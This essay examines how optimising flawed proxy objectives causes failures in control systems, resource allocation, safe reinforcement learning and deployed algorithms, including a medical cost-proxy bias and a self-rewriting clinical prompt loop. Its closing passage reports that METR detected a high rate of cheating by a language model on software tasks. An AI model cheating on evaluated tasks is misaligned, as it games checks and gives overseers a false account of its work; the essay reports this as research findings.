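In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) trained neural networks to balance a pendulum on a moving cart. Each step earned 1 if the cart was within 0.2 metres of the centre and the pendulum within 0.2 radians of upright, and 0 otherwise, so a cart at 0.19 metres scored as well as one at the centre. They trained one network on a detailed model of the laboratory equipment and another on a linear model without friction.

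Both networks balanced the pendulum in simulation. But when Xu and Tran tested the second network, trained on the less accurate model, on the detailed model, the cart swung slightly past the 0.2-metre limit, and this controller failed on the physical equipment. The network trained on the detailed model coped with disturbances and small differences between the model and the equipment. Both networks had the same reward, which did not favour keeping the cart away from the limit, so the reward alone cannot explain the failure. The failure also required the inaccurate model, whose error a wider margin might have absorbed.

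A plant operator can also shrink the necessary margin by controlling the temperature more tightly. Halving the furnace's temperature variation would halve every margin in the table and recover €33 an hour at the 5 per cent level. But tighter feedback reacts more strongly to each measurement, which can make the loop less tolerant of model errors.

### Doyle's counterexample

Control theory has an exact version of this problem. In linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, the system is linear, normally distributed noise affects both its state and the measurements, and the cost is a weighted sum of squares of the state and the control input. The optimal controller uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state from the measurements, then multiplies the estimate by fixed numbers to get the control input.

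Two margins describe how much model error a feedback loop can tolerate. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the system's response to a command can differ from the model before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, in degrees of a cycle. An optimal controller that measures the whole state exactly has guaranteed margins. The response can be any multiple of the modelled one greater than one half, and the phase margin is at least 60 degrees. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that there are no guaranteed margins when the controller has to estimate the state.

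Doyle proves this with a system that has two state variables. Let q be the weight on errors in the state, σ the strength of the disturbances, and g the ratio of the real response to the modelled one. The loop can be stable only if

g < 1 + 1/(d·f), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

With q and σ both equal to 1, a motor that is 6 per cent stronger than the model makes the loop unstable. With both at 1,000, an excess of 0.1 per cent is enough. Increasing q and σ can make the tolerance arbitrarily small, whether the motor is stronger or weaker than the model. The controller is optimal in every case because its cost is calculated only at g = 1.

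The result shows that LQG controllers have no guaranteed stability margins, but not how common small margins are. In this example, the margins shrink as the designer puts less weight on control effort or assumes stronger disturbances. The system is unstable without control, but Doyle notes that stable systems can have equally small margins. He concludes that designers must test the margins of each LQG controller.

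Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, show that searching over policies leads to the same result. They converted Doyle's example to discrete time and improved policies from 30,000 random starting points, without building the model's structure into the policy.

| Controller | Cost | Stable range of g | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | 137,300 | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.070 degrees |
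| Best policy from the search | 148,800 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 | 0.331 degrees |

The learned policy's cost was 8 per cent higher than the optimal policy's, and it tolerated slightly more error. More search would have brought it closer to the optimal policy and its smaller margins. Venkataraman and Seiler calculated each policy's expected reward exactly, so noisy reward estimates cannot have caused the small margins. Their remedy is to disturb the system's input at random during training. This improved the margins in Doyle's example and in a simple model of a flexible body. Larger disturbances made the policy more robust but reduced its performance further.

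### The Bode sensitivity integral

Doyle's example concerns one class of optimal controllers. A result by Hendrik Bode limits every controller of a linear system with one input and one output. Let L be the combined response of the controller and the system at frequency ω, and define the sensitivity as S = 1/(1 + L). Feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance at that frequency by the size of S, so a value of 0.5 halves it and a value of 2 doubles it. The largest value of S also measures the margin, because its inverse is the distance between L and −1, the point at which the loop becomes unstable. Bode's integral is

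∫₀^∞ ln|S(iω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the unstable poles).

An unstable pole corresponds to a motion that grows if left uncontrolled, and the pole's real part is the growth rate. For a stable system and controller, the right-hand side is zero, so suppressing disturbances at some frequencies requires amplifying them at others. Halving disturbances over one band of frequencies requires doubling them over another band of equal width, or raising them by 19 per cent over a band four times as wide.

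The formula assumes that the closed loop is stable and that L falls at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies. *Lecture 16* (Frazzoli, 2011) also gives the case where L falls only as 1/ω. The right-hand side is then smaller by a fixed amount, which leaves more room for suppression. For a nonlinear controller such as a neural network, the integral applies only to small movements around an operating point where a linear approximation is accurate.

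Stein (1989) lectured to control engineers on this integral in *Respect the Unstable*. The published version (Stein, 2003) compares design to digging a ditch, in which the earth removed from one place must pile up in another. In principle, a designer could make the amplification negligible by spreading it over an infinite range of frequencies. In practice this is impossible, because nobody knows accurately how real equipment responds above a certain frequency. Stein calls that frequency the available bandwidth, and useful control must happen below it.

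He applies this to the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. Without control, its nose would pitch away from level at a rate of up to 6 per second, fast enough to multiply a deviation by about 400 in one second. The bending of the fuselage and the speed of the computers limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians per second. Its designers wanted good control up to 3 radians per second. Under Stein's assumptions about the shape of S, the smallest possible peak is

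exp((6π + 3)/40) ≈ 1.7.

For a stable aircraft with the same equipment and performance, the peak would be exp(3/40), or about 1.08. The peak of 1.7 left a phase margin of about 35 degrees, but the military standard required 45.

Several teams had used automated tools to optimise such a controller, but none found an acceptable design. According to Stein, the tools obscured the reason, and the teams agreed only late in the project that the limit was unavoidable. The aircraft flew with an exemption from the standard and completed 374 test flights without incident. A small margin can thus be reasonable when the designers know about it and measure it, as they did here in flight.

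Limits on the actuators, which move an aircraft's control surfaces, create a sharper boundary. In Stein's simulation of the X-29 with limited actuator speed, the aircraft responded in an orderly way to small commands. As commands grew, the actuators saturated at their maximum speed, and a slightly larger command made the aircraft diverge. Unstable oscillations involving saturated actuators caused a prototype of the Saab JAS-39, another unstable aircraft without a learned controller, to crash in 1989. A second crash in 1993 had similar causes.

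### Learned controllers for unstable systems

Sznaier and Bozdag (2025), in *Challenges in Model Agnostic Controller Learning for Unstable Systems*, give an example in which direct optimisation removes the margin altogether. At each step, their system multiplies its output by a number above 1, here 1.1, and adds the control u. The controller must make the output follow a pulse, with the smallest possible tracking error e. A search over simple controllers found

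u(now) = u(before) + e(now) − 1.1 × e(before).

The controller follows the pulse perfectly after one step, and its total error is 9 per cent smaller than that of the best controller that keeps the system stable. But the last two terms cancel for an error that grows by exactly 10 per cent per step, which is how disturbances grow in this system, so the controller does not respond to them. A single nudge of 0.001 to the control produces an error larger than 1, the height of the pulse, after about a hundred steps. This failure does not appear in training without disturbances, and the control signal itself remains small.

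Changing to a neural network did not remove the fault. Sznaier and Bozdag prove that any continuous controller with finite memory that achieves the lower tracking error for pulses of every height must have the same fault, and a small trained network behaved as predicted. Two plausible corrections to the training, a penalty on control effort and noise added to the pulse the controller had to follow, also left the cancellation in place.

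Adding noise to the control produced a stable controller but reduced performance by 25 per cent. For a different system, this was not enough, and small disturbances to the target made the control grow without limit. Using this remedy therefore requires knowing where disturbances can do damage. In the original example, the best alternative was to learn a stabilising controller first and then train a second one on top of it to improve performance. This came close to the best stable performance, but Sznaier and Bozdag show that the method is safe only for systems whose inverse is also stable.

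Other tests suggest that the problem extends beyond such small examples. *Stable Modular Control via Contraction Theory for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that the boundary of stability need not align with expected return, so a policy can be locally optimal and still unstable. In its numerical example, the share of unstable motion increased as learning progressed, and a stability constraint prevented this. *React to Surprises* (2025) compares ordinary neural-network policies with a design that guarantees stability. On one problem, the ordinary policies did not reliably learn to stabilise the system. Those that did reached about the same cost as the guaranteed design, so the guarantee reduced performance little or not at all on that problem.

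Making a controller tolerate model error usually reduces its performance. Svedlund, Cronrath and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, measured this loss for a simulated motor with a small additional lag that its designers had neglected. They tested one controller that learned directly from data and another that used a model estimated from data. They made each as fast as possible while keeping the peak of S at or below 1.7, with a similar limit on overshoot. The optimum still lay on a constraint, but this constraint was at a safe distance from instability. Times are in units of the motor's main time constant.

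| Neglected lag | Rise time, learned directly | Rise time, learned through a model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 2.97 | 0.31 |
| 0.05 | 23.0 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 54.2 | 1.11 |

A lag of one hundredth of the main time constant made the directly learned controller more than ten times slower at the required margin. These figures come from one linear example. Svedlund and colleagues report that filtering the signals greatly reduces this sensitivity.

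Requiring robustness to model error can also shrink the certified region of safe operation. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) certifies the starting positions and speeds from which a neural network will stabilise a pendulum. The certified region was smaller when the guarantee had to hold for every pendulum whose response lay within a set range of the model's than in a companion test that bounded the effect of disturbances. This smaller region was still 7.6 times as large as the one a conventional method could certify.

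An operator without a model can measure margins by experiment. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) describes such tests for gain and delay, based only on whether each trial succeeds or fails. For example, an engineer could add a delay between the controller and the machine and increase it until the loop no longer settles. The result holds only for the operating point tested, because a nonlinear system that is stable around one point may be unstable around another.

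## Tail concentration behind good averages

In the phone example, a policy raised average throughput by cutting off the five phones at the edge of the cell. Designers with limited protection to allocate face a similar choice. Protection lowers the average loss most where trouble is common, so a design tuned to the average provides little protection where trouble is rare.

### Highly optimised tolerance

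Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, studied this choice with a model forest on a square grid. Each cell either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on the grid, more often in some regions than others, and burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The yield is the average share of cells that still hold trees afterwards. Leaving a cell empty means one less tree, but a line of empty cells stops a fire.

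In this model, the designer knows where sparks tend to land. In one version, the designer plants trees one at a time, always in the cell that raises the expected yield most. On a 32-by-32 grid, this gave yields above 0.9. Firebreaks were dense where sparks were common, which kept fires there small, but large unbroken patches of trees remained where sparks were rare.

The sizes of the resulting fires followed a power law, which means that the chance of a fire larger than a given size falls only as a fixed power of that size. Very large fires are therefore far more common than under a normal distribution. The sparks did not have a heavy-tailed distribution, so the design produced the heavy tail. The tail also depended on sparks being more likely in some places than others, because if they are equally likely everywhere, the best design has patches of equal size and no heavy tail.

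Carlson and Doyle use the term highly optimised tolerance (HOT) for such designs because they tolerate the expected hazards well but are fragile to others. If a tree grows in one cell of a firebreak, fire can spread into the next patch. If sparks begin to land evenly over a forest designed for an uneven distribution, large fires become more frequent than small ones. Carlson and Doyle mention that engineers commonly remedy this by accepting slightly less than the highest yield, much as an operator keeps a margin from a limit.

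A forest planted at random, at the density that gives such forests their best yield, had larger fires on average than the optimised forest, and its distribution of fire sizes had an even heavier tail. Whether optimisation has worsened the tail therefore depends on the design used for comparison.

### Dividing a fixed resource

A simpler model shows how much protection each event receives. Suppose a network operator divides one unit of backup capacity between three kinds of fault. When a fault occurs, it is a power dip with probability 0.9, a cut cable with probability 0.09 and a flooded exchange with probability 0.01. If the operator reserves an amount rᵢ for fault i, that fault causes a loss of 1/rᵢ. The operator wants to minimise the expected loss,

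p₁/r₁ + p₂/r₂ + p₃/r₃, with r₁ + r₂ + r₃ = 1.

Adding backup for fault i lowers the expected loss at the rate pᵢ/rᵢ². At the best division, this rate is the same for all three faults, because otherwise the operator could lower the expected loss by moving backup from a fault with a low rate to one with a high rate. So rᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ, and the loss 1/rᵢ is proportional to 1/√pᵢ. The table compares this division with three others.

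| Division of the backup | Loss from power dip | Loss from cut cable | Loss from flood | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| In proportion to probability | 1.11 | 11.11 | 100.00 | 3.00 |
| In proportion to its square root (lowest expected loss) | 1.42 | 4.50 | 13.49 | 1.82 |
| In proportion to its cube root (lowest expected squared loss) | 1.69 | 3.64 | 7.56 | 1.92 |

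The division with the lowest expected loss produces losses in the ratio 1 : 3.2 : 9.5 for the three faults, with the rarest fault causing the largest loss. Compared with equal shares, this division lowers the expected loss by 39 per cent but makes a flood 4.5 times as damaging. It also concentrates loss in the tail, where the rarest 1 per cent of faults account for 7.4 per cent of total loss, up from 1 per cent.

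The example is the one-dimensional case of a model that Manning, Carlson and Doyle analyse in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*. In d dimensions, the loss falls roughly as 1/rᵈ, and the best allocation is proportional to the probability raised to the power 1/(1 + d). On a two-dimensional surface such as a forest, the same three probabilities would give losses in the ratio 1 : 4.6 : 20.

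### When concentrated losses are a failure

If the operator's true objective is the expected loss, and the probabilities are right, the operator should accept a loss of 13.49 from a flood, because any other division would lose more on average. Expected loss could be a reasonable objective for an operator that pays customers a fixed sum for each minute of lost service and can easily afford the largest payment. A heavy tail alone therefore does not show that the proxy is mis-specified.

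It becomes a failure if harm grows faster than the size of the loss. A hospital's batteries may cover a short interruption but not one ten times as long. If harm grows with the square of the loss, the best division is the last one in the table, which makes a flood 44 per cent less damaging but raises the expected loss by 5.6 per cent. An operator that minimised the expected loss here would have used the wrong proxy, even if it knew the probabilities perfectly.

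The other way to fail is to use the wrong probabilities. Suppose floods actually make up 5 per cent of faults and power dips 86 per cent. The division that seemed best now has an expected loss of 2.30, when the operator could have achieved 2.11. Leaving an event out of the estimates is worse, because the optimiser reserves nothing for it and the loss in this model has no upper limit. A rare event is easily left out, since an operator with records of 100 independent faults has a 37 per cent chance of having seen no floods if their true share is 1 per cent.

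### A risk-averse forest

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, argue that maximising yield is unwise even if the designer makes no mistakes. They compare it to gambling, where a player who maximises expected total return will eventually lose everything, but one who accepts a lower return can avoid ruin.

They changed the forest designer's objective from the expected yield to the expected value of

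u(s) = (1 − s)^α/α,

where s is the share of the forest that burns. With α = 1, the designer cares only about the average. Lower values of α make the designer more averse to large fires. At α = −3, losing 90 per cent of the forest is about 143 times as bad as losing half of it, compared with 1.8 times when α = 1. Newman and colleagues call the resulting designs COLD, for "constrained optimization with limited deviations".

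Risk aversion cut off the tail of the power law. Small fires followed almost the same distribution as before, but whenever α was negative, the probability of a fire fell to zero as its size approached that of the whole forest. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, risk aversion lowered the mean yield by less than 2 per cent, from 0.904 to 0.900 at α = −3 and to 0.888 at α = −5.

Newman and colleagues note that limiting large events could increase the average loss more if firebreaks were expensive, or in the kind of resource model used for the backup example. Manning and colleagues agree that a heavy penalty on large events moves resources towards preventing them and increases the average loss. The two groups therefore disagree little about the mathematics. The important question is whether the designer, or the process that shaped the system, is risk-neutral.

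Newman and colleagues also conjecture that a COLD design holds up better when there are mistakes, because its largest patches are smaller. They did not test this, but the backup example is consistent with it. If floods are five times as common as the operator believed, the cube-root division has an expected loss of 2.16, compared with 2.30 for the square-root division. An operator who is unsure about rare events may have reason to be risk-averse even if only the average matters.

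It is unclear how well these models describe real losses. In the version that Newman and colleagues solved, a fire ten times as large is about 32 times rarer in two dimensions, but they cite data on real forest fires that imply a factor of only about 3. The resource model of Manning and colleagues also gives a factor of about 3, and they report good agreement with wildfires, power cuts and the sizes of web files. But a matching power law is weak evidence that optimisation caused the losses, because randomly planted forests can produce power laws too, as Carlson and Doyle point out. They regard extreme sensitivity to small changes in the design as a better sign of optimisation.

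### Limits on the probability of a loss

An operator might try to control the tail by limiting how often large losses occur. In finance, value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with a chosen probability α. Keeping VaR below x means that losses exceed x in at most a fraction α of cases, but it does not limit how large those losses can be.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases, takes their size into account. If q(u) is the loss that a fraction u of cases do not exceed, then

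CVaR_α = (1/α) × ∫ q(u) du, from u = 1 − α to u = 1.

In the backup example with the lowest expected loss, CVaR is 13.5 for the worst 1 per cent of faults. For the worst 10 per cent it is 5.4, because nine in ten of those faults are cut cables.

Suppose a regulator requires that at most 1 per cent of faults cause a loss above 3. The operator can comply by reserving exactly a third of the backup for cut cables. If it divides the rest to minimise the expected loss, a power dip causes a loss of 1.66 and a flood 15.7. This reduces the share of faults with a loss above 3 from 10 to 1 per cent, partly by making floods 17 per cent more damaging. The cube-root division has the same expected loss, 1.92, but a flood causes less than half as much damage under it.

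If the regulator instead required CVaR for the worst 1 per cent to be at most 10, the operator would have to give floods more backup. The expected loss would rise by only 0.7 per cent, from 1.82 to 1.83. A limit on CVaR also limits the probability of a loss above that limit, as *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) explains for the returns of a four-legged robot. If the worst 1 per cent of losses average at most 10, no more than 1 per cent of losses can exceed 10, but the worst 1 per cent can still average more than 10 when only 1 per cent of losses exceed it.

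CVaR can hide a rare loss if the chosen fraction is too large. For the worst 10 per cent of faults, the division that made floods more damaging lowers CVaR from 5.4 to 4.3, because it reduces the loss from the much more frequent cut cables. A limit on CVaR therefore needs a fraction small enough to isolate the events that worry the designer.

### Basak and Shapiro's investor

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, prove a similar result for investors. In one numerical example, an investor starts the year with wealth of 1 and may finish it below 0.9 with a probability of at most 1 per cent. Within that limit, the investor maximises expected utility, a measure of satisfaction that rises with wealth but ever more slowly. The investor can choose in advance how much wealth to have in each possible state of the market, and protection is most expensive in the worst states.

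When the limit affects the investor's choice, the best plan treats three groups of states differently:

- In good states, the investor follows the same kind of plan as one with no limit, but ends up with somewhat less wealth.
- In intermediate states, the investor buys just enough protection to finish with 0.9.
- In the worst states, which together have a probability of exactly 1 per cent, the investor buys no protection.

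To protect wealth in intermediate states, the investor gives up wealth in all the others, including the worst. Basak and Shapiro prove, under standard assumptions about preferences and prices, that expected losses in the worst states are at least as large as they would be without the limit. The investor's preferences and wealth do not affect which states go unprotected. The model also predicts that if many investors follow such limits, the stock market will be more volatile when prices are falling.

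As a remedy, Basak and Shapiro limit the expected shortfall in wealth below 0.9, valued at today's prices, instead of the probability of a shortfall. The investor then buys partial protection in the worst states and ends up with more wealth in them than an investor with no limit. This resembles a limit on CVaR, but it measures losses below a fixed floor rather than over a fixed fraction of cases.

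The size of the problem depends on the kind of risk. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) added sudden price jumps to such a model and found that the investor moved closer to protecting every state, which reduced the extra losses. The mechanism does not seem specific to finance. The backup operator responds in the same way because it also has a fixed budget and a limit that ignores the size of the largest losses.

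### Worst cases in learned network controllers

In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki looked for large losses in three learned controllers that perform well on average. Sage sets how fast a computer sends data, Pensieve chooses the quality of streamed video, and Park assigns jobs to servers.

They did not simply look for difficult conditions, because every controller performs badly on a link with no capacity. For each sequence of network conditions e, they calculated the regret,

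(reward of the best reference policy under e) − (reward of the learned controller under e).

REGUARD, a system by Hè and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to generate sequences on which a controller has high regret, meaning that it does much worse than a reference. For Sage, the reference was the best of three conventional rules on the same emulated link. For Park, it was the best of three simple rules for choosing a server. For Pensieve, they found the reference by trying every combination of quality settings over a short period. Any regret REGUARD finds is a lower bound on the controller's worst case, because the search may miss a worse sequence.

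Sage fell short of the achievable performance by an average of 1.7 per cent under normal conditions and by 64 per cent under the conditions that REGUARD found. Park's average gap rose from 0.3 to 43 per cent. Pensieve's gap was about 5,600 times as large as normal, but this figure depends heavily on how much its score penalises long pauses in the video.

Park failed because, when small jobs dominated the workload, it sent 76 per cent of all jobs to one slow server, compared with 6 per cent normally. At least one fast server was idle in 98 per cent of the steps, so the cluster was not overloaded. One of the simple rules sent most of the same jobs to fast servers. Under normal conditions, Park sent 53 per cent of jobs to fast servers and 29 per cent to slow ones.

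These results show that a good average can hide large, avoidable losses, but they do not measure tail concentration. Hè and colleagues searched for the bad conditions, so the results do not indicate how often such conditions occur or what share of all losses they cause. Sage also had an average gap of 41 per cent under conditions drawn at random from the permitted range, so its failures are not confined to a few contrived sequences, although conditions in real networks do not follow that random distribution. Hè and colleagues tested only finished controllers, so the results also do not show whether training increased the rare losses as it improved the average.

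REGUARD also protects the controllers without retraining them. It compares the controller's actions with the reference's in the bad cases, then derives simple rules for recognising a risky state and correcting the action. For example, a rule may make Sage send slightly more slowly, or stop Park from choosing an overloaded server. When no rule applies, the controller acts as usual.

In the worst cases found, one round of protection removed 85 per cent of the gap for Pensieve and 80 per cent for Sage. The reported figure for Park is 79 per cent, but the paper gives Park's original gap as 43 per cent in one place and 33 per cent in another. The smaller gap implies a reduction of 73 per cent. Repeating the search against the protected controllers found much smaller gaps. After three rounds, the gap was 3.8 per cent for Sage and 2.4 per cent for Park.

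None of the three controllers lost performance under normal conditions. Retraining Sage on difficult conditions was less successful. Three versions reduced the gap in the worst cases by 30 to 51 per cent but made the normal gap roughly 9 to 16 times as large. In these tests, correcting a few states therefore improved the tail with less harm to normal performance than changing the whole policy.

### Controllers trained to limit the tail

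Safe reinforcement learning usually maximises the return while keeping the average cost per episode within a budget. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give an example of how the average can hide high-cost episodes. If 90 episodes out of 100 have no cost and the other ten have a cost of 100 each, the average is 10. A budget of 25 would allow this, although the average over the worst tenth of episodes (the CVaR) is 100. Many training methods raise the penalty on cost only when the average exceeds the budget, so they treat this policy the same as one with a cost of 10 in every episode.

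Five standard methods were tested on simulated robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The task used to compare all five had a budget of 25 per episode.

| Method | Return | Average cost | Average cost of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

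Only CPO kept the average cost within the budget, but the cost in its worst tenth of episodes was more than five times the budget. It also achieved little of the task. The other four methods exceeded the budget on average, so an operator could have noticed the problem without CVaR.

Policies with an acceptable average but an unacceptable tail may be fairly uncommon. *BCPPO* (2026) reports that 18 of 175 trained policies met the budget on average but exceeded it in CVaR. Most combinations of method and task did not show this pattern.

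Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring the tail within the budget. On navigation tasks with many hazards, they tested four kinds of stricter constraint, including penalties based directly on CVaR. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero, but the tail remained unsafe. In the task shown in the table, CVaR stayed above about 130 and often increased.

The results were much better for simulated running robots with a speed limit. On the two tasks where the standard methods had the worst tails, a controller trained on CVaR kept tail costs within budget without a collapse in return. Controllers that limited only the average cost, but were trained with a lower budget, did the same, so a CVaR objective was not necessary on these tasks.

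Other experiments also found that the loss of average performance from limiting tail risk varies. *BCPPO* compares a controller that limits CVaR with six other methods on five tasks. In 13 of the 30 comparisons, the controller did at least as well on both return and CVaR, and better on at least one. In the other 17, one method had the higher return and the other the lower CVaR. These comparisons use averages over five training runs, without a correction for the number of comparisons. In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025), a controller trained with a CVaR constraint moved more cautiously than one indifferent to risk. In some navigation tasks, constrained training gave a higher reward than unconstrained training.

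Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference depends on how often a robot can complete an episode that is both safe and productive. The running robots often did so. On the navigation tasks, safe episodes either achieved little or were too rare to reduce the cost of the worst tenth of episodes. The experiments do not establish that this caused the difference, but an engineer can check how often safe and productive episodes occur before giving up average performance to improve the tail.

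## Whether observed failures were predictable

Models and simulations show that a flawed objective can produce churn, boundary instability and tail concentration. It is harder to establish whether one did so in a particular system, because an investigator who knows about a failure can nearly always find something the objective left out.

### A test in two parts

A failure supports the argument if it meets two conditions. First, someone who knew the proxy and the system it acts on could have predicted that type of failure. Second, changing the objective or the optimisation pressure, with all else fixed, changes the failure.

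The first condition guards against hindsight only if the forecast is specific enough to be wrong, because a list of everything a reward omits will contain the cause of almost any later failure. The second guards against coincidence, since a reward may omit switching costs while the switching comes from training noise, as in the Atari agents studied by Schaul and colleagues. The phone failure studied by Kalntis and colleagues meets both conditions, because the phone's objective gave handover delay little weight and raising only that weight stopped the switching.

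The real cases that follow are all failures that people noticed and published, so they cannot show how often predicting failure from a wrong proxy would be a false alarm. Such false alarms are possible, since four of the nine wrong proxies that Pan and colleagues built did no harm.

### Medical cost as a proxy for need

American health systems use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). The hospital they studied automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and prompted doctors to consider the programme for those above the 55th. The developer had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical costs, without using race as an input.

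The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, average costs the following year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of illnesses, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to barriers to care and to how the health system treats Black patients. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understates how ill Black patients are. In a simulation that removed the gap in illness between Black and White patients with the same score, the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

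To test the effect of the proxy, the researchers trained three new predictors on the same data with the same method, changing only the quantity each one predicted. The table describes the patients each predictor placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Quantity predicted | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
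| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The choice of target nearly doubled the Black share of the group, so the case meets the second condition. The developer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing cost with an index of predicted health and predicted cost, with the rest of the training unchanged, reduced the excess to 7,758, or by 84 per cent.

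The case also meets the first condition, though the choice of cost as the target was not enough on its own to predict the bias. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs. Anyone who combined that fact with the choice of target could have worked out the direction of the bias, but not its size, so the bias was foreseeable in this sense even if nobody foresaw it.

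Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled. Random selection at each level of the score would have given 18.3 per cent, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level would have given 26.9 per cent.

This case is close to tail concentration, because the harm falls on a group that makes up 12 per cent of the sample while the overall measure looks good. It is weaker evidence about optimisation, because nobody varied how hard the developer optimised. Obermeyer and colleagues found no sign that the programme had a large effect on the health measures they used, so feedback also played little part.

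### A loop that rewrites its own instructions

*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) describes Pythia, a system at Massachusetts General Hospital that got worse as it revised its own instructions. Those instructions tell a language model how to decide whether a clinical note records a given symptom. In every round the model classifies 200 notes, and further calls to the same model explain its errors and rewrite the instructions. Pythia has targets for sensitivity, the share of true cases it finds, and specificity, the share of other notes it correctly clears. Each rewrite addresses whichever target the system has missed, starting with sensitivity if it has missed both.

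Cagan and colleagues checked each round on 200 other notes. They report F1, which is high only if the system finds most cases and most of the notes it flags are real cases.

| Symptom | Share of notes with the symptom | F1, first round | F1, seventh round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog after Covid | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 |

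For brain fog, sensitivity swung between 0 and 1. In the third and sixth rounds the system found no cases, yet its accuracy was 95 to 97 per cent. Only about six of the 200 notes recorded brain fog, so a classifier that never flagged a case would be about 97 per cent accurate.

The Pythia paper does not support treating the collapse as a plain case of a bad proxy. Pythia did not optimise accuracy, and instructions that find no cases have a sensitivity of zero, the worst possible score on one of its two targets. According to the paper, each attempt to raise specificity overshot and cut sensitivity, and the attempt to recover sensitivity then destabilised the system further. The research group's own summary, CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), instead describes a system that raised its scores by becoming more conservative, and calls accuracy the number that most systems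 optimise. High accuracy did not cause the collapse, though it would have hidden it from an operator who watched nothing else.

An engineer could have predicted some of this from the design. A loop that alternates between two competing targets, with no limit on the size of each correction, is likely to oscillate. The rarest symptom had only six cases, so a single note changes its sensitivity by 17 percentage points, and its results should be the least stable. But F1 fell by 64, 17 and 45 per cent for symptoms found in 3, 12 and 23 per cent of notes, so a prediction based on rarity would have ranked chest pain and shortness of breath in the wrong order. These figures contradict Cagan and colleagues' description of severity as inversely proportional to prevalence.

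Nobody changed Pythia's targets while keeping the rest fixed, so the experiment cannot show that the targets were at fault. It does provide some evidence about optimisation pressure. Cagan and colleagues added a selector that let all seven rounds finish and then chose the one with the best F1 on the notes used for development. It chose the first round for all three symptoms, avoiding the decline by discarding all later optimisation. They also added an agent that redirected the search whenever results stopped improving. This raised F1 for brain fog to 0.47 on the development notes but left it at zero on the notes not used for development. Less optimisation against the same targets therefore did less harm, though the evidence is one sequence of seven rounds per symptom, and for brain fog the second round would have scored 0.44 on the notes not used for development.

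### Production failures that operators noticed late

*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) lists seven kinds of failure in commercial systems that handle about a billion events a day, and two of the seven fit the argument.

In one case, a recommendation system trained on engagement began to show people very repetitive content. Its usual measures of ranking accuracy stayed good and its click rate stayed flat, but people viewed less in each session and stopped scrolling sooner. The operators confirmed the loss of diversity only one to two weeks after it began, when they measured how varied the recommendations were. At a billion events a day, that delay covers 7 to 14 billion events. In the other case, a ranking system raised its click rate while retention and trust declined, and the problem took several weeks to detect.

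Anyone who read either objective could have identified the danger, because a count of clicks measures neither variety nor long-term value. The delays in noticing the failures do not show that they were unpredictable. Pandey attributes the first delay to the fact that nobody was monitoring diversity, which was also missing from the objective. The operators could have seen from the proxy what else they needed to measure.

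The catalogue falls short on the second condition. Pandey describes no trial in which an operator changed only the objective, and gives no figures for how far diversity or retention fell. The feedback loop he describes, in which users' reactions to popular items become the next round of training data, is plausible, but one author's account cannot rule out a change in the audience or the supply of content as the cause. Most of the other five failures began in the surrounding software. Correcting the reward would not, for example, have stopped a timed-out service from supplying old cached data that later steps treated as complete. Nor would it have stopped an early step in another case from matching a client to the wrong record, a match that every later step relied on.

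### How to score a model that cheats

METR (2026), a non-profit research group, evaluated OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the results.

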